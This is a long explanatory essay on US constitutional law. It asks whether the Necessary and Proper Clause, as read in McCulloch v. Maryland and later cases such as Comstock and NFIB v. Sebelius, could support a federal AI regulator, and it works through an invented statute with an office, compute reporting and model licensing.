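# Implied federal powers and a new AI regulator: what the Necessary and Proper Clause can and cannot support

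## The question and the background it needs

The Necessary and Proper Clause is the last of the powers that Article I, Section 8 of the US Constitution gives Congress. It lets Congress pass laws on matters that the other listed powers do not cover, as long as those laws help carry out powers that the Constitution does grant. The Supreme Court gave its best-known reading of the Clause in McCulloch v. Maryland (1819), when it allowed Congress to charter a national bank as a means of using its listed financial powers. The Constitution does not mention banks, artificial intelligence, computing power or an agency to regulate them. Several members of Congress now want to create an AI regulator. Whether the reasoning that supported the bank would also support that agency depends on what the agency would do and who claims the power to do it.

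### How federal power is built

A state legislature can pass a law on almost any subject unless a constitution forbids it. California, New York and Illinois already have safety statutes for the most capable AI models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill. None of those states needed a grant of power from the US Constitution to pass them.

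The first section of Article I, which FindLaw's *The Constitution's Necessary and Proper Clause* reproduces, gives Congress "All legislative Powers herein granted". The words "herein granted" limit Congress to the powers in the Constitution. The powers that the document lists are called enumerated powers. Some are very broad, such as the powers to tax, to regulate interstate commerce and to raise armies, while others are narrow, such as the power to establish post offices. A federal statute, a law that Congress enacts, must rest on at least one power that the Constitution grants.

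The list omits powers that any working government needs. Lawson and Siegel, in *Necessary and Proper Clause*, point out that the Constitution assumes federal departments and officers will exist, yet no clause expressly empowers Congress to create them. Congress has specific power to punish counterfeiting and piracy, but no clause expressly gives it a general power to punish people who break federal law. Lawyers trace both powers to the Necessary and Proper Clause. The clause, given in full in Annenberg Classroom's *Article I, Section 8*, lets Congress pass "all Laws which shall be necessary and proper for carrying into Execution" the powers listed before it and "all other Powers vested by this Constitution" in the federal government or in any of its departments or officers.

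A power that Congress holds in this way is an implied power. The Clause covers only laws that carry some other power into execution, so anyone defending a statute under it has to identify that other power. There is an old dispute over how loose the connection may be, and Gary Lawson and Neil Siegel, the law professors who wrote that joint account, take opposite sides. Siegel reads the Clause broadly, while Lawson thinks the Court has read it far too generously. Both accept that Congress may use it to create federal offices.

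An agency is a body in the executive branch that carries out statutes, and it has only the authority that a statute gives it. For example, the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' pending *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and would apply to models above a fixed amount of computing power. The Under Secretary could "by regulation increase" that amount, but the text grants no matching power to reduce it. An Under Secretary with strong evidence that smaller models were dangerous too would still have to ask Congress to lower the threshold. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that a court can set aside agency action that conflicts with the governing statutes, even when the agency was following an order from the president.

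That order is itself limited. An executive order is a written directive by which a president tells the government what to do or tries to set policy. Presidents have issued them since George Washington, although the Constitution does not mention them and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. To have the force of law, an order must be based on either the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or a delegation from Congress. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952), the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue the order "must stem either from an act of Congress" or from the Constitution, as quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders*.

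Executive orders are also easier to undo than statutes, because repealing a statute takes another statute. President Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Two different gaps

People who object that a power "isn't in the text" may mean that the Constitution doesn't name it, which is a constitutional gap, or that no statute names it, which is a statutory gap.

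A constitutional gap arises when Congress wants to pass a law on a subject that no enumerated power mentions, and the question is whether Congress may act at all. McCulloch addresses that question. A statutory gap arises when a president or an agency wants to do something that no Act of Congress mentions, and the question is whether Congress ever gave them that authority. McCulloch does not address this second question, because Congress had passed a statute chartering the bank, and the case did not raise whether the Treasury could have opened one on its own initiative.

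The Clause's wording also supports this. It empowers Congress to "make all Laws" and mentions departments and officers only as holders of powers that Congress may help carry out by legislating. A Commerce Department official therefore gains no new power from the Clause until Congress legislates under it.

The word "implied" makes it easy to confuse Congress's implied powers with an agency's implied authority. Richards notes that Congress can delegate power to the president by implication as well as expressly, so officials sometimes hold authority that no statute spells out. But courts find such authority by interpreting what Congress granted in a particular statute. The Supreme Court is also much stricter with agencies when the stakes are high, so an argument that works for Congress may fail for an agency. According to Lawson and Siegel, the Court has never struck down a federal law on the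 stated ground that it was not "necessary" to carry out a federal power. By contrast, under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress.

Closing one gap does not close the other. The 2010 health care law plainly ordered most people to buy insurance, so there was no statutory gap. But in NFIB v. Sebelius (2012), five justices held that the Necessary and Proper Clause did not support the order, and the requirement survived only as a tax. In Youngstown, the gap was statutory. Black's opinion accepted that Congress could have authorized Truman's seizure of the steel mills, but Congress had not done so, and Truman lost.

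### Compute, frontier models, reporting and licensing

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. It is measured in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Lawmakers and engineers count operations in two ways. A total, such as 10^26 operations, measures how much arithmetic a whole training run took. A rate, such as 10^20 operations per second, measures how fast a cluster (a group of linked machines) can work. At that rate, a cluster needs a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. At a third of that speed, the same run takes about five weeks. A cluster with a tenth of the capacity can also complete the run, in roughly 116 days at full speed.

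A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A statute needs a more precise definition so that companies can tell whether it applies to them. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose developer has used more than 10^26 operations to train it, including any later fine-tuning (further training on top of the original run). A foundation model learns from broad data, produces general output and adapts to a wide range of tasks. A developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model, but compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and sometimes a poor one. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses capability instead. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well models perform in cyber operations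 and to set the threshold from that test. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and excelled at breaking into networks could therefore fall under the order but outside the bill.

Compute reporting is a legal duty to tell the government about large training runs or large computing clusters. A company under such a duty might have to disclose how much compute it used, where the machines are and when the run began. It does not need permission, and it can continue without waiting for the government to review the report. Many AI bills instead contain incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would make developers report events such as the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A compute report is due even when nothing has gone wrong, so the government can learn from it who is building large models before there is any trouble. Either duty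 needs a penalty behind it. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan, the penalty for breaching the FRONTIER Act's reporting section is up to $1 million per violation per day.

A licensing rule forbids an activity, such as releasing a model, until the government gives permission. Unlike other strong controls, it blocks the activity even when the government does nothing. Under a statute that lets an official halt a dangerous model, the developer may release the model, and the official has to notice the danger, make a finding and defend it. Under a licensing rule, the developer has to wait, so an office that is slow, understaffed or undecided keeps the model off the market without making any finding. A bill that mentions licenses may not require them for models. In the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the licenses go to outside organizations that check developers' safety work, and the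 models need none.

### The position in December 2026

No federal statute creates an agency that licenses AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals in Congress, each with a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and one, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. The executive branch already reviews models before release, under an order that asks companies to take part voluntarily. Six large companies have also made voluntary promises to the White House to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

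### An example statute

The bills are hard to use as test cases because their sponsors keep changing them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding certain safety duties, but by December, Hashim and colleagues report, none of the three proposals overrode stronger state laws. The sponsors of another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, published only an outline on November 19. In the announcement, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Don Beyer invited comments on the forthcoming legislative text. A fixed, invented statute is easier to reason about, and the one used here has three parts.

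- Part A creates an office in the Commerce Department to administer the Act.
- Part B requires a report every quarter from anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, or who holds a cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second.
- Part C forbids anyone to release a covered model without a license from the office. A covered model is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

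Each part burdens private people more than the last. Part A places no burden on them because it only arranges the government's own affairs. Part B requires them to hand over information. Its two triggers cover different businesses. A developer that rents all its machines must report because of its training run, and a data center owner that has never trained a model must report because of its cluster, even if the machines are idle. Part C stops people from doing something they could otherwise lawfully do. Someone could consistently think that Congress may enact Part A, probably may enact Part B and may not enact Part C, or that it may enact all three but under different enumerated powers. Later sections test each part.

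How much of the statute Congress has passed also matters. Suppose Congress enacts all three parts, and a developer releases a covered model without applying for a license, then argues in court that Congress had no power to require one. That dispute is over a constitutional gap, and McCulloch will be among the first cases the government's lawyers cite.

Suppose Congress enacts only Parts A and B. The new office is alarmed by the first quarter's reports and announces that nobody may release a covered model without its approval. The office cannot justify this by arguing that licensing is a useful means of acting on the reports, as the bank was a useful means of managing the nation's money, because the Necessary and Proper Clause lets Congress, not the office, choose such means. A judge could therefore believe that Congress has the power to pass Part C and still rule against the office.

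Or suppose Congress enacts nothing, and the president signs an order that copies Part C. The order would need support from Article II or an existing statute, however useful licensing might be. The actual order of June 2026 opens, as White House orders commonly do, by invoking the authority of the Constitution and the laws of the United States. It has little need of that authority where AI developers are concerned, because it only invites them to submit their models for early review, which a president can do without a licensing statute.

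## How McCulloch v. Maryland justified a national bank

### The quarrel of 1791

Congress fought over a national bank 28 years before the Supreme Court ruled on one. In December 1790 Alexander Hamilton, the first Secretary of the Treasury, asked Congress to charter a Bank of the United States. A charter was then a special government grant that turned a group of investors into a corporation. Under the plan described in *The Limits of Congressional Power* (Reinstein, 2016), the bank would start with $10 million in capital, far more than the country's three state-chartered banks had combined. Private investors would run the bank and own most of it, and the federal government could buy up to a fifth of the shares. Hamilton wanted private managers because he thought investors would not trust a bank that politicians ran.

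James Madison led the opposition to the bank in the House of Representatives. Both sides agreed that the Constitution listed no power to create banks or corporations. Madison did not think the Necessary and Proper Clause supplied one, because he read it to cover only "direct and incidental" means. The bank's supporters had started from the power to borrow and inferred a power to gather capital, then a power to create a bank, and then a power to grant a charter. Madison said that with enough inferences like these, Congress could do anything.

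Madison also argued that some powers are too important to infer. The Constitution lists a power to raise armies, although one could have inferred it from the power to declare war. He concluded that the drafters had listed every power that important, and that they would have listed a power to create corporations if they had wanted Congress to have it.

The House passed the bill anyway, 39 to 20, with only five of its 24 Southern members in favor. President Washington was still unsure and asked Hamilton and Secretary of State Thomas Jefferson for advice, according to Annenberg Classroom. Jefferson's *Opinion on the Constitutionality of the Bill for Establishing a National Bank* opens with a list of state laws that the charter would override, including rules on whether foreigners could own land and who inherited it. He read "necessary" to cover only means without which a listed power would be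 useless. He thought any looser reading would give Congress "a boundless field of power", as quoted in Liberty Fund's *Jefferson on Taxes and the General Welfare*. Attorney General Edmund Randolph also thought the bill unconstitutional. Washington had Madison draft a veto message, preserved as *To George Washington from James Madison*, in case he decided against the bill.

Hamilton, who wrote last, admitted in his *Opinion on the Constitutionality of the Bank* that he felt unusual concern about the outcome because the measure was his own. He argued that "necessary" often means only useful or conducive to something, and that the question was whether the bank had a "natural relation" to one of the government's lawful ends. Washington sided with him and signed the bill.

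### The second bank and Maryland's tax

The first charter ran out in 1811. During the War of 1812 the Treasury had trouble borrowing, partly because banks in New England, where the war was unpopular, refused to lend. Madison, by then president, came round to supporting a national bank, and in April 1816 Congress chartered a second one with $35 million in capital.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *McCulloch v. Maryland* gives the facts of the lawsuit that followed. The bank opened a branch in Baltimore in 1817. In February 1818 Maryland taxed every bank operating in the state without a charter from the state legislature. Such a bank had to either print its notes on stamped paper bought from the state, at prices from ten cents for a five-dollar note to twenty dollars for a thousand-dollar note, or pay $15,000 a year in advance. James McCulloch, the branch's cashier, issued notes on unstamped paper.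 John James sued him for the penalties, half of which went to the informer under Maryland's law.

Maryland's courts ruled against McCulloch. The Supreme Court then had to decide whether Congress had the power to create the bank and, if it did, whether Maryland could tax the bank's branch. In March 1819 Chief Justice John Marshall, writing for a unanimous Court, answered yes to the first question and no to the second.

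### Marshall's argument

Marshall started with history. The first Congress had debated the bank thoroughly before approving it, and a later Congress had revived it after seeing what happened without it. He thought this practice deserved weight on a doubtful question about the division of powers, but added that the law would stand even if the question were new.

Marshall then accepted Maryland's strongest point, that neither "bank" nor "incorporation" appears among the listed powers. But nothing in the Constitution rules out implied powers. The earlier Articles of Confederation had left to the states every power not "expressly" delegated to Congress. The Tenth Amendment also reserves undelegated powers to the states or the people, but it omits the word "expressly". Marshall thought its drafters had probably left the word out to avoid the trouble it had caused. The omission shows that Congress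 can have implied powers but not which ones, a question he left to a "fair construction" of the whole Constitution.

Chief Justice Marshall wrote that a constitution listing every means of using every power would be as long as a legal code, and the public would never understand it. He therefore expected the text to set out the main powers and leave the lesser ones to inference. For example, a government that has to collect taxes in one region and pay soldiers in another must have some way to move the money. Maryland accepted this and denied only that Congress could create a corporation for this purpose.

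Marshall replied that nobody creates a corporation for its own sake. People incorporate a charity to run the charity, and a city to govern the city well. A corporation is therefore a means, and Congress can use one, like other means, to carry out a listed power. Marshall made this argument before relying on the Necessary and Proper Clause.

Maryland's lawyers argued that the Clause narrowed Congress's choice of means, because "necessary" covered only those it could not do without. Marshall first replied that in ordinary speech "necessary" frequently means only that one thing is "convenient, or useful, or essential to another". He then pointed to Article I, Section 10, which stops states from taxing imports or exports except where "absolutely necessary" for carrying out their inspection laws. If "necessary" already meant indispensable, "absolutely" would add nothing.

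Marshall also showed what Maryland's reading would do to laws that everyone accepted. The Constitution lets Congress establish post offices and post roads. People had inferred from this a power to carry the mail, and from that a power to punish anyone who robbed it. A post office can exist without a law against mail robbery, so Maryland's reading would void that law, along with most federal criminal law.

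Marshall also argued from the Clause's position and wording. It appears in Article I, Section 8, among the powers of Congress rather than the limits on them, and its wording seems to add to those powers. This is one of his weaker points. Reinstein, who defends the opinion, doubts that the argument is persuasive, since some clauses in the list of powers may limit others. Marshall himself concluded only that the Clause does not *reduce* whatever choice of means Congress would have had without it.

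Marshall ended his argument with a test that lawyers still quote. If the end is "legitimate" and "within the scope of the Constitution", Congress may use any means that are "appropriate" and "plainly adapted to that end", as long as the Constitution does not prohibit them and they are consistent with its "letter and spirit".

Marshall held that the bank was clearly an appropriate means of carrying out federal powers. About 250 state banks were in business by 1815, and Maryland's side argued that they made a national bank unnecessary. Marshall thought this was irrelevant because Congress decides how necessary an appropriate means is, and a court that reviewed that judgment would be doing the legislature's work. He then held that Maryland could not tax the operations of the bank's branch there, because a state may not burden a lawful means that the federal government uses. Maryland could still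 tax the bank's real estate on the same terms as other real estate in the state.

### The listed powers behind the bank

A common summary has the bank resting on Congress's powers to tax and spend. Marshall's own list is longer and does not mention spending as a separate power. He named the powers to collect taxes, to borrow money, to regulate commerce, to declare and conduct war, and to raise and support armies and navies. He did not go on to explain what the bank did for each of them. Hamilton had done so in 1791, and Reinstein uses Hamilton's report and opinion to supply the missing links:

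- **Taxes.** The bank's notes circulated throughout the country and the government accepted them as payment, so people could pay federal taxes without finding gold or silver.
- **Borrowing.** The bank gave the government one large lender to turn to. State banks had been too small for this in 1791, and foreign banks might refuse to lend in wartime.
- **Commerce.** The bank gathered small pools of money from many investors and lent it to merchants and manufacturers. Its uniform notes also made trade between states easier.
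- **War and the armed forces.** Raising an army quickly takes credit, which the bank could provide. Marshall himself mentioned the need to move money across the country to support troops.

Some scholars doubt that Marshall meant the list as the bank's legal basis. The law professor David Schwartz, for example, reads it as a general illustration of how large federal powers are. When Marshall discussed the bank itself, he called it useful for the government's "fiscal operations", but no clause of the Constitution gives Congress power over fiscal operations as such.

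Reinstein has a good answer. The powers Marshall listed closely match those Hamilton had named, and Marshall had already set out Hamilton's list in his biography of Washington. Hamilton had also argued that the money powers, taken together, put Congress in charge of the nation's finances, and that a national bank was a normal tool for that job. Marshall's phrase "fiscal operations" fits this argument well. But Marshall declared that the bank was plainly adapted to its ends without explaining how, so the opinion gives little guidance today on how close a connection must be.

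### Two limits on implied powers

Marshall kept two limits on implied powers. The first is that the Court must hold a law void if Congress, "under the pretext of executing its powers", passes it to accomplish something that the Constitution does not entrust to the federal government. Under this rule, Congress could not have chartered a "bank" that held no federal money, made no loans and existed only to write rules for the states' schools.

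The reach of this limit is less clear, because Marshall did not explain how a court should recognize a pretext. Reinstein applies the limit only to implied powers. On this view, Congress may use a listed power for any reason the Constitution does not forbid, but an implied power is legitimate only because of what it does for a listed one. This distinction would matter for a law requiring licenses for AI models. If the requirement is itself a regulation of interstate commerce, Congress's wish to prevent accidents does not count against it. If it is only a means of regulating commerce, its supporters have to show that it actually serves that purpose.

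The other limit comes from Marshall's discussion of corporations. He allowed Congress to infer a power to create them because that power was not "a great substantive and independent power" like making war, levying taxes or regulating commerce. Congress has powers of that kind only if the Constitution lists them.

This sounds like Madison's argument from 1791, and some judges and scholars read it that way. In the 2012 health insurance case, Chief Justice John Roberts quoted Marshall's phrase when he concluded that the Necessary and Proper Clause did not authorize the requirement to buy insurance. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas used the same idea two years later in a case about treaties. If importance is the test, a power to decide which AI models may be released looks vulnerable.

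But Marshall upheld the bank while describing it as an essential instrument of the government's finances. Reinstein argues that "independent" is the important word. Congress can use a listed power for its own sake and in any case it likes, but it can use an implied power only to carry out a listed one. Marshall similarly reasoned that a power to create corporations "in any case whatever" would have had to be listed, but a power to create them as a means of carrying out a listed power did not. He also accepted that Congress has an implied power to punish crimes, which is among the most serious powers a government has.

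Reinstein's reading fits the opinion better and avoids a practical problem with Madison's version, since no one has a reliable way to measure whether a power is "great". The dispute is unresolved, however. Reinstein reported in 2016 that the Court had never struck down a law for using a great substantive and independent power, but three justices had by then endorsed the idea.

### The dispute over "necessary"

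The ruling drew attacks at once. Madison, who by then accepted that the bank was constitutional, thought Marshall's reasoning left no practical limit on Congress, according to Teaching American History's *McCulloch v. Maryland*. Marshall took the unusual step of defending the decision in newspaper essays under a pen name. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the bank and called it unconstitutional despite the Court's ruling, according to the same source. As the veto showed, McCulloch permits Congress to use a means but does not oblige Congress or a president to agree that the means is constitutional.

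*What McCulloch v. Maryland Got Wrong* (Calabresi, Kostial and Lawson, 2023) tests Marshall's claim that "necessary" frequently meant "convenient" or "useful". The paper takes an originalist approach, looking for what the words of the Constitution meant to the public that ratified it. It uses dictionaries from the period and large collections of American texts from 1770 to 1786 and British parliamentary debates from 1803 to 1819 to examine whether the words Marshall offered as synonyms were used like "necessary", whether writers often qualified "necessary" with words such as "absolutely", and what the whole phrase "necessary and proper" conveyed. It concludes that "necessary" meant something considerably stronger than "useful", and that Marshall and Hamilton were wrong.

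But they do not say that the Court decided McCulloch wrongly or adopt Jefferson's view that a means must be indispensable. They think a better fit may be Madison's reading, from a letter he wrote after the decision, that a law must have "some obvious and precise affinity" with the power it carries out. In modern terms, they suggest, courts could ask whether a law is congruent and proportional to its task, a test the Supreme Court already uses for laws enforcing the Fourteenth Amendment. Two of the three reviewed leading cases on federal power under this stricter test and found only a few that would probably be decided differently.

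Engdahl's *The Necessary and Proper Clause as an Intrinsic Restraint* focuses on what the Clause requires Congress to show rather than on Marshall's definition. He points out that the Clause is itself one of the listed powers, so he considers the term "implied powers" a misnomer. The Clause authorizes *laws* for carrying out other powers. Each provision of a statute therefore needs its own connection to a listed power, even if the regulated activity has a large effect on the economy.

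Under Engdahl's test, the government could not defend Part B of the example statute just by showing that AI training matters to interstate commerce. It would have to show that the *reports* help Congress carry out a listed power. A requirement that developers submit their employees' wedding photographs would fail the test, however important the AI industry was.

Reinstein defends Marshall mainly by citing early practice. The first Congress passed a law in 1789 to build and maintain lighthouses. Running a lighthouse does not regulate commerce, but it helps ships that carry goods between states and from abroad. The same Congress set up governments for the territories and wrote a labor code for sailors. Its members then heard Madison's narrow reading of the Clause in the bank debate and voted against him by nearly two to one.

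This evidence is strong against Jefferson's reading, since lighthouses are useful for regulating commerce but not indispensable to it. It is weaker against Calabresi and his colleagues. The 1791 bank vote shows what a majority in Congress was willing to do, possibly for economic or regional reasons, but not what voters and delegates thought "necessary" meant in 1788. Lighthouses would also probably satisfy Madison's test, because their connection to shipping is obvious enough.

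Marshall's claim about ordinary usage has not held up well, but most of his other arguments against Maryland did not depend on it. The contrast with "absolutely necessary" shows that "necessary" alone means something less than indispensable, and the example of mail robbery shows that early Congresses could not have worked under Jefferson's rule. Neither argument proves that "necessary" means merely useful, because the word could mean something in between. But the Court only had to reject Maryland's position, and these arguments are enough for that.

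The remaining gap may also be smaller than it first appears. Reinstein does not think any imaginable link between a law and a listed power is enough. He reads "plainly adapted" in light of Hamilton's opinion, which required an "obvious relation" between the measure and its end. That is close to Madison's "obvious and precise affinity". Under either test, a clear connection to a listed power would be enough, but a thin one might not be. The broad reading remains the law, and in *United States v. Comstock* (2010) the Court required only a rational relation between the statute and a listed power.

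The critics and defenders disagree more sharply about who has to show the connection between a law and a listed power. Engdahl wants courts to respect a judgment that Congress actually made, even a mistaken one, but not to invent a justification that Congress never considered. Reinstein replies, in effect, that the Constitution does not require Congress to explain itself, so courts will often have to assume a connection. He agrees that a record helps when the connection is not obvious. Few members of the first Congress understood banking, and Hamilton's report showed them how a private bank could help the government borrow and collect taxes. The sponsors of an AI statute could satisfy both scholars on this point by holding hearings and recording how each provision serves a listed power.

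### What a comparison with the bank must match

Congress had created the bank by statute, and everything Marshall wrote about choosing means concerned the legislature's choices. He did allow the bank some flexibility in carrying out the Act. The charter did not say where the branches should go, and he let the bank choose the locations because its duties under the charter required branches. That flexibility still came from a statute, so an office with only Parts A and B of the example statute could not use the passage about branches to claim a licensing power.

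**The government itself used the bank.** Marshall described the bank as an instrument that the government employed to carry out its powers, even though private investors held 80 percent of the shares. The government borrowed from the bank and accepted its notes, and the charter did not require anyone to become a customer or forbid state banks to operate. Part A of the example statute is similar, but Parts B and C impose requirements on private developers.

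The mail robbery example is a closer match for Parts B and C than the bank. It shows that a law carrying out a listed power can bind private people and punish them. But that law protected a service the government was already running, and a rule about releasing AI models does not obviously protect such a service. Supporters would need to identify a federal operation that the rules protect or assist, or base the rules directly on a listed power, such as the power over interstate commerce.

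**The bank served several listed powers at once.** If a court had rejected its connection to commerce, its connections to borrowing and taxing would have remained. An AI statute could have the same advantage if it served, for instance, both commerce and defense. But citing more powers does not by itself strengthen a weak connection. Hamilton's argument from the combined money powers worked because taxing, borrowing and coining money all concern the nation's finances, which the bank helped to manage. Anyone who defends an AI license by combining commerce, spending and defense would have to name something the license does for all three.

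## How courts test an implied power now, applied to creating an agency

### Comstock and its five considerations

Courts still quote Marshall's test, but a judge applying it today will probably start with the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Comstock* (2010). Six days before Graydon Comstock was due to finish a 37-month federal sentence for receiving child pornography, the government certified him as sexually dangerous. Under a 2006 statute, the certificate kept him in custody, and a federal judge could commit him to a federal facility for as long as he remained dangerous. Comstock argued that Congress had no power to pass such a law because the Constitution leaves the general job of protecting the public from dangerous people to the states.

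The Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that Congress may use a listed power, such as the power over interstate commerce, to make some conduct a crime. It may then imprison offenders, run the prisons that hold them, and protect the prisons' neighbors from the inmates. In his view, detaining a dangerous prisoner after the sentence ends is one more step. Comstock's side argued that Congress could go only one step beyond a listed power. Breyer answered with Marshall's mail robbery example, which also goes more than one step beyond the power to establish post offices.

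The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Comstock* (2010) concluded that the Clause will sometimes support a law that carries out a power that is itself only implied. An AI office would need that support because it would administer reports and licenses that may themselves be only a means of carrying out a power the Constitution lists.

Breyer gave five considerations and said that he took them together:

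1. The Clause is broad, and a statute needs only a rational relation to a listed power.
2. The federal government had a long history in the area. It had looked after mentally ill prisoners since 1855, and since 1949 it had been able to hold some of them past the end of their sentences.
3. Congress had sound reasons for the law, since the government is responsible for the people in its custody.
4. The law made room for the states. The Attorney General had to ask the prisoner's home state, or the state that had tried him, to take him, and had to hand him over if it agreed.
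5. The law was narrow and its link to a listed power was not too remote. It had reached 105 people, out of more than 188,000 federal inmates.

Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *United States v. Comstock*, thought the law carried out no listed power (Thomas, 2010). Justice Antonin Scalia joined nearly all of the opinion. The commerce power may support a law against shipping child pornography, but in Thomas's view a law that detains a man for what he might do later does not regulate commerce, however many implied powers connect the two. Thomas also asked whether a statute must satisfy all five of the majority's considerations or whether three would be enough, and which three.

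Breyer did not say how to weigh the considerations, so they serve better as a checklist than as a formula. Justices Anthony Kennedy and Samuel Alito voted to uphold the law, but with reservations. Kennedy wanted the government to be able to demonstrate in fact the law's link to an enumerated power, and Alito wanted that link to be substantial. The law professor Ilya Somin, in *Taking Stock of Comstock* (2010), described the decision as a step toward a "virtual blank check" for Congress. That seems too strong, because much of Breyer's reasoning depends on Comstock already being a federal prisoner.

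### Sabri and Kebodeaux

The Supreme Court also relied heavily on an existing federal connection in two other cases. Basim Sabri, a real estate developer who wanted to build a hotel in Minneapolis, offered bribes to a city council member. A federal statute makes it a crime to bribe officials of any body that receives at least $10,000 in federal funds, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the bribe affected the federal money. Sabri argued that the statute was invalid without that requirement. Justice David Souter rejected the argument in his opinion for the Court in *Sabri v. United States* (2004). He reasoned that Congress may spend money for the general welfare, and that the Clause also lets it keep corrupt officials from wasting that money. Because money is interchangeable, a dishonest official puts the federal share at risk whichever account the bribe concerns.

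Sabri is a modern version of the mail robbery example, since the law it upheld protected something the government was already doing. The case would support a law against bribing a state university that uses a federal grant to test AI models, but not a law requiring a license for a model that no federal program has funded, bought or used.

The other case concerned Anthony Kebodeaux, an airman whom a court-martial convicted of a sex offense in 1999. He served three months, left the Air Force and settled in Texas. In 2006 Congress rewrote the federal rules on registering sex offenders. Kebodeaux updated his registration when he moved from San Antonio to El Paso in 2007, but not when he moved back later that year. The Cato Institute's *United States v. Kebodeaux*, a brief on his side, argued that upholding his detention would let Congress regulate almost anyone, and that Comstock's considerations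 favored him. In 2013 the Court ruled for the government, seven to two, but on narrow grounds. Kebodeaux had owed federal registration duties from the day he left the service, the 2006 law only changed their details, and Congress has a listed power to make rules for the armed forces. Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the result but warned in a separate opinion that the Clause gives Congress no general power to police the public.

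Comstock was in federal custody, Minneapolis had accepted federal money and Kebodeaux had served in the Air Force. A private AI developer may have no such relationship with the federal government. Parts B and C of the example statute therefore need their own direct connection to a listed power, which these cases do not provide.

### What "proper" excludes

The Court has given Congress wide latitude on what is "necessary" but has said much less about what is "proper". In *The Individual Mandate and the Proper Meaning of "Proper"*, Somin (2012) says that for 220 years the Court never gave anything close to a full account of the word, and that the health insurance case began to provide one.

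The 2010 health care law made insurers accept people who were already ill and limited how much extra insurers could charge them. With those rules alone, healthy people could wait until they got sick to buy insurance, and premiums would rise for everyone else. The government argued that the requirement to buy insurance was an integral part of the scheme and so a necessary means of regulating the insurance market. In the Supreme Court case *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), Chief Justice Roberts was willing to assume that the requirement was necessary, but he held that it was not proper.

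Roberts reasoned that earlier cases had approved powers that derived from a listed power and served it. In those cases, Congress had regulated people who were already within its reach, as Comstock was. The insurance requirement instead took people who were doing nothing Congress could regulate and made them do something it could regulate. Roberts thought this let Congress "create the necessary predicate" for using its own power, and that if it could do so here, it could bring almost anyone under federal regulation.

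Five justices rejected the government's argument, but not in a single opinion. Blackman (2012), in *Instant Analysis*, reports that Roberts wrote for himself on this point, Justices Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas and Alito reached the same conclusion in a joint dissent, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and three colleagues disagreed with them all. Lower courts soon differed over how to treat these opinions. A federal judge in Vermont treated Roberts's opinion as controlling, while a judge in Texas declined to add Roberts's vote to those of the four dissenters. Ginsburg objected that Roberts gave judges no way to tell an independent power from a derivative one. Her objection is fair, because his distinction is clear for the insurance requirement but hard to apply to much else.

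It does not obviously threaten the example statute. Part B applies to people who already train large models or own large clusters, and Part C to people who have chosen to release a model, so neither requires anyone to enter the business. A law that made every owner of a large cluster train a model for the government to study would be much closer to what Roberts rejected.

The word "proper" also bars Congress from ordering state officials to carry out federal programs. A 1993 federal handgun law required local police chiefs and sheriffs to check buyers' backgrounds until a national system was ready. Two sheriffs sued, and in Printz v. United States (1997) the Court ruled for them, five to four. Scalia's opinion held that a law conscripting state officers to run a federal program is not a "proper" means of regulating commerce, however useful it may be.

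An AI statute therefore could not require California's attorney general to collect compute reports or county inspectors to visit data centers. It could invite them to help, but if they declined, the new office would need its own inspectors. A sponsor should not count on saving money by using state staff.

### Part A against the five considerations

Part A, which only sets up the office, is the easiest part of the example statute to defend.

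**Breadth of the Clause.** This consideration favors every statute equally, so a court would go on to ask which listed power the office helps carry out. Assuming for now that the reporting duty in Part B is a valid use of the commerce power, someone has to receive the reports, check them and pursue the companies that file nothing. The office is then two steps from the listed power, closer than the statute in Comstock was. It would also pass Engdahl's stricter test, because the office itself helps carry out the power, regardless of the size of the AI industry.

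**History.** How much history supports a new AI agency depends on how broadly a court describes the subject. Federal supervision of AI has almost no history, but federal offices have existed since the first year of the government. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) recounts how the First Congress set up departments of Foreign Affairs, War and the Treasury in 1789. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to deal with the railroads, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914. In *Comstock*, Breyer asked about the care of mentally ill prisoners in general, even though the rules for sexually dangerous ones were new. A court that described Part A as broadly would ask whether Congress has long created offices to carry out its laws, and would find more than two centuries of practice.

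In *Comstock*, the Court found a sound reason for the statute in the government's responsibility for its own prisoners. Congress's reason for creating an AI agency would be that it wants someone to carry out its own law. That is a very strong reason, since reporting rules would achieve little if nobody read the reports.

**State interests.** Part A takes nothing away from the states. California can keep its AI safety law and the staff who enforce it, and no state official has to answer to the new office. A clause overriding state AI laws would change this, but it would be a separate provision and would have to be defended separately.

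Part A's scope is very narrow because it directly affects only people who choose to work for the office.

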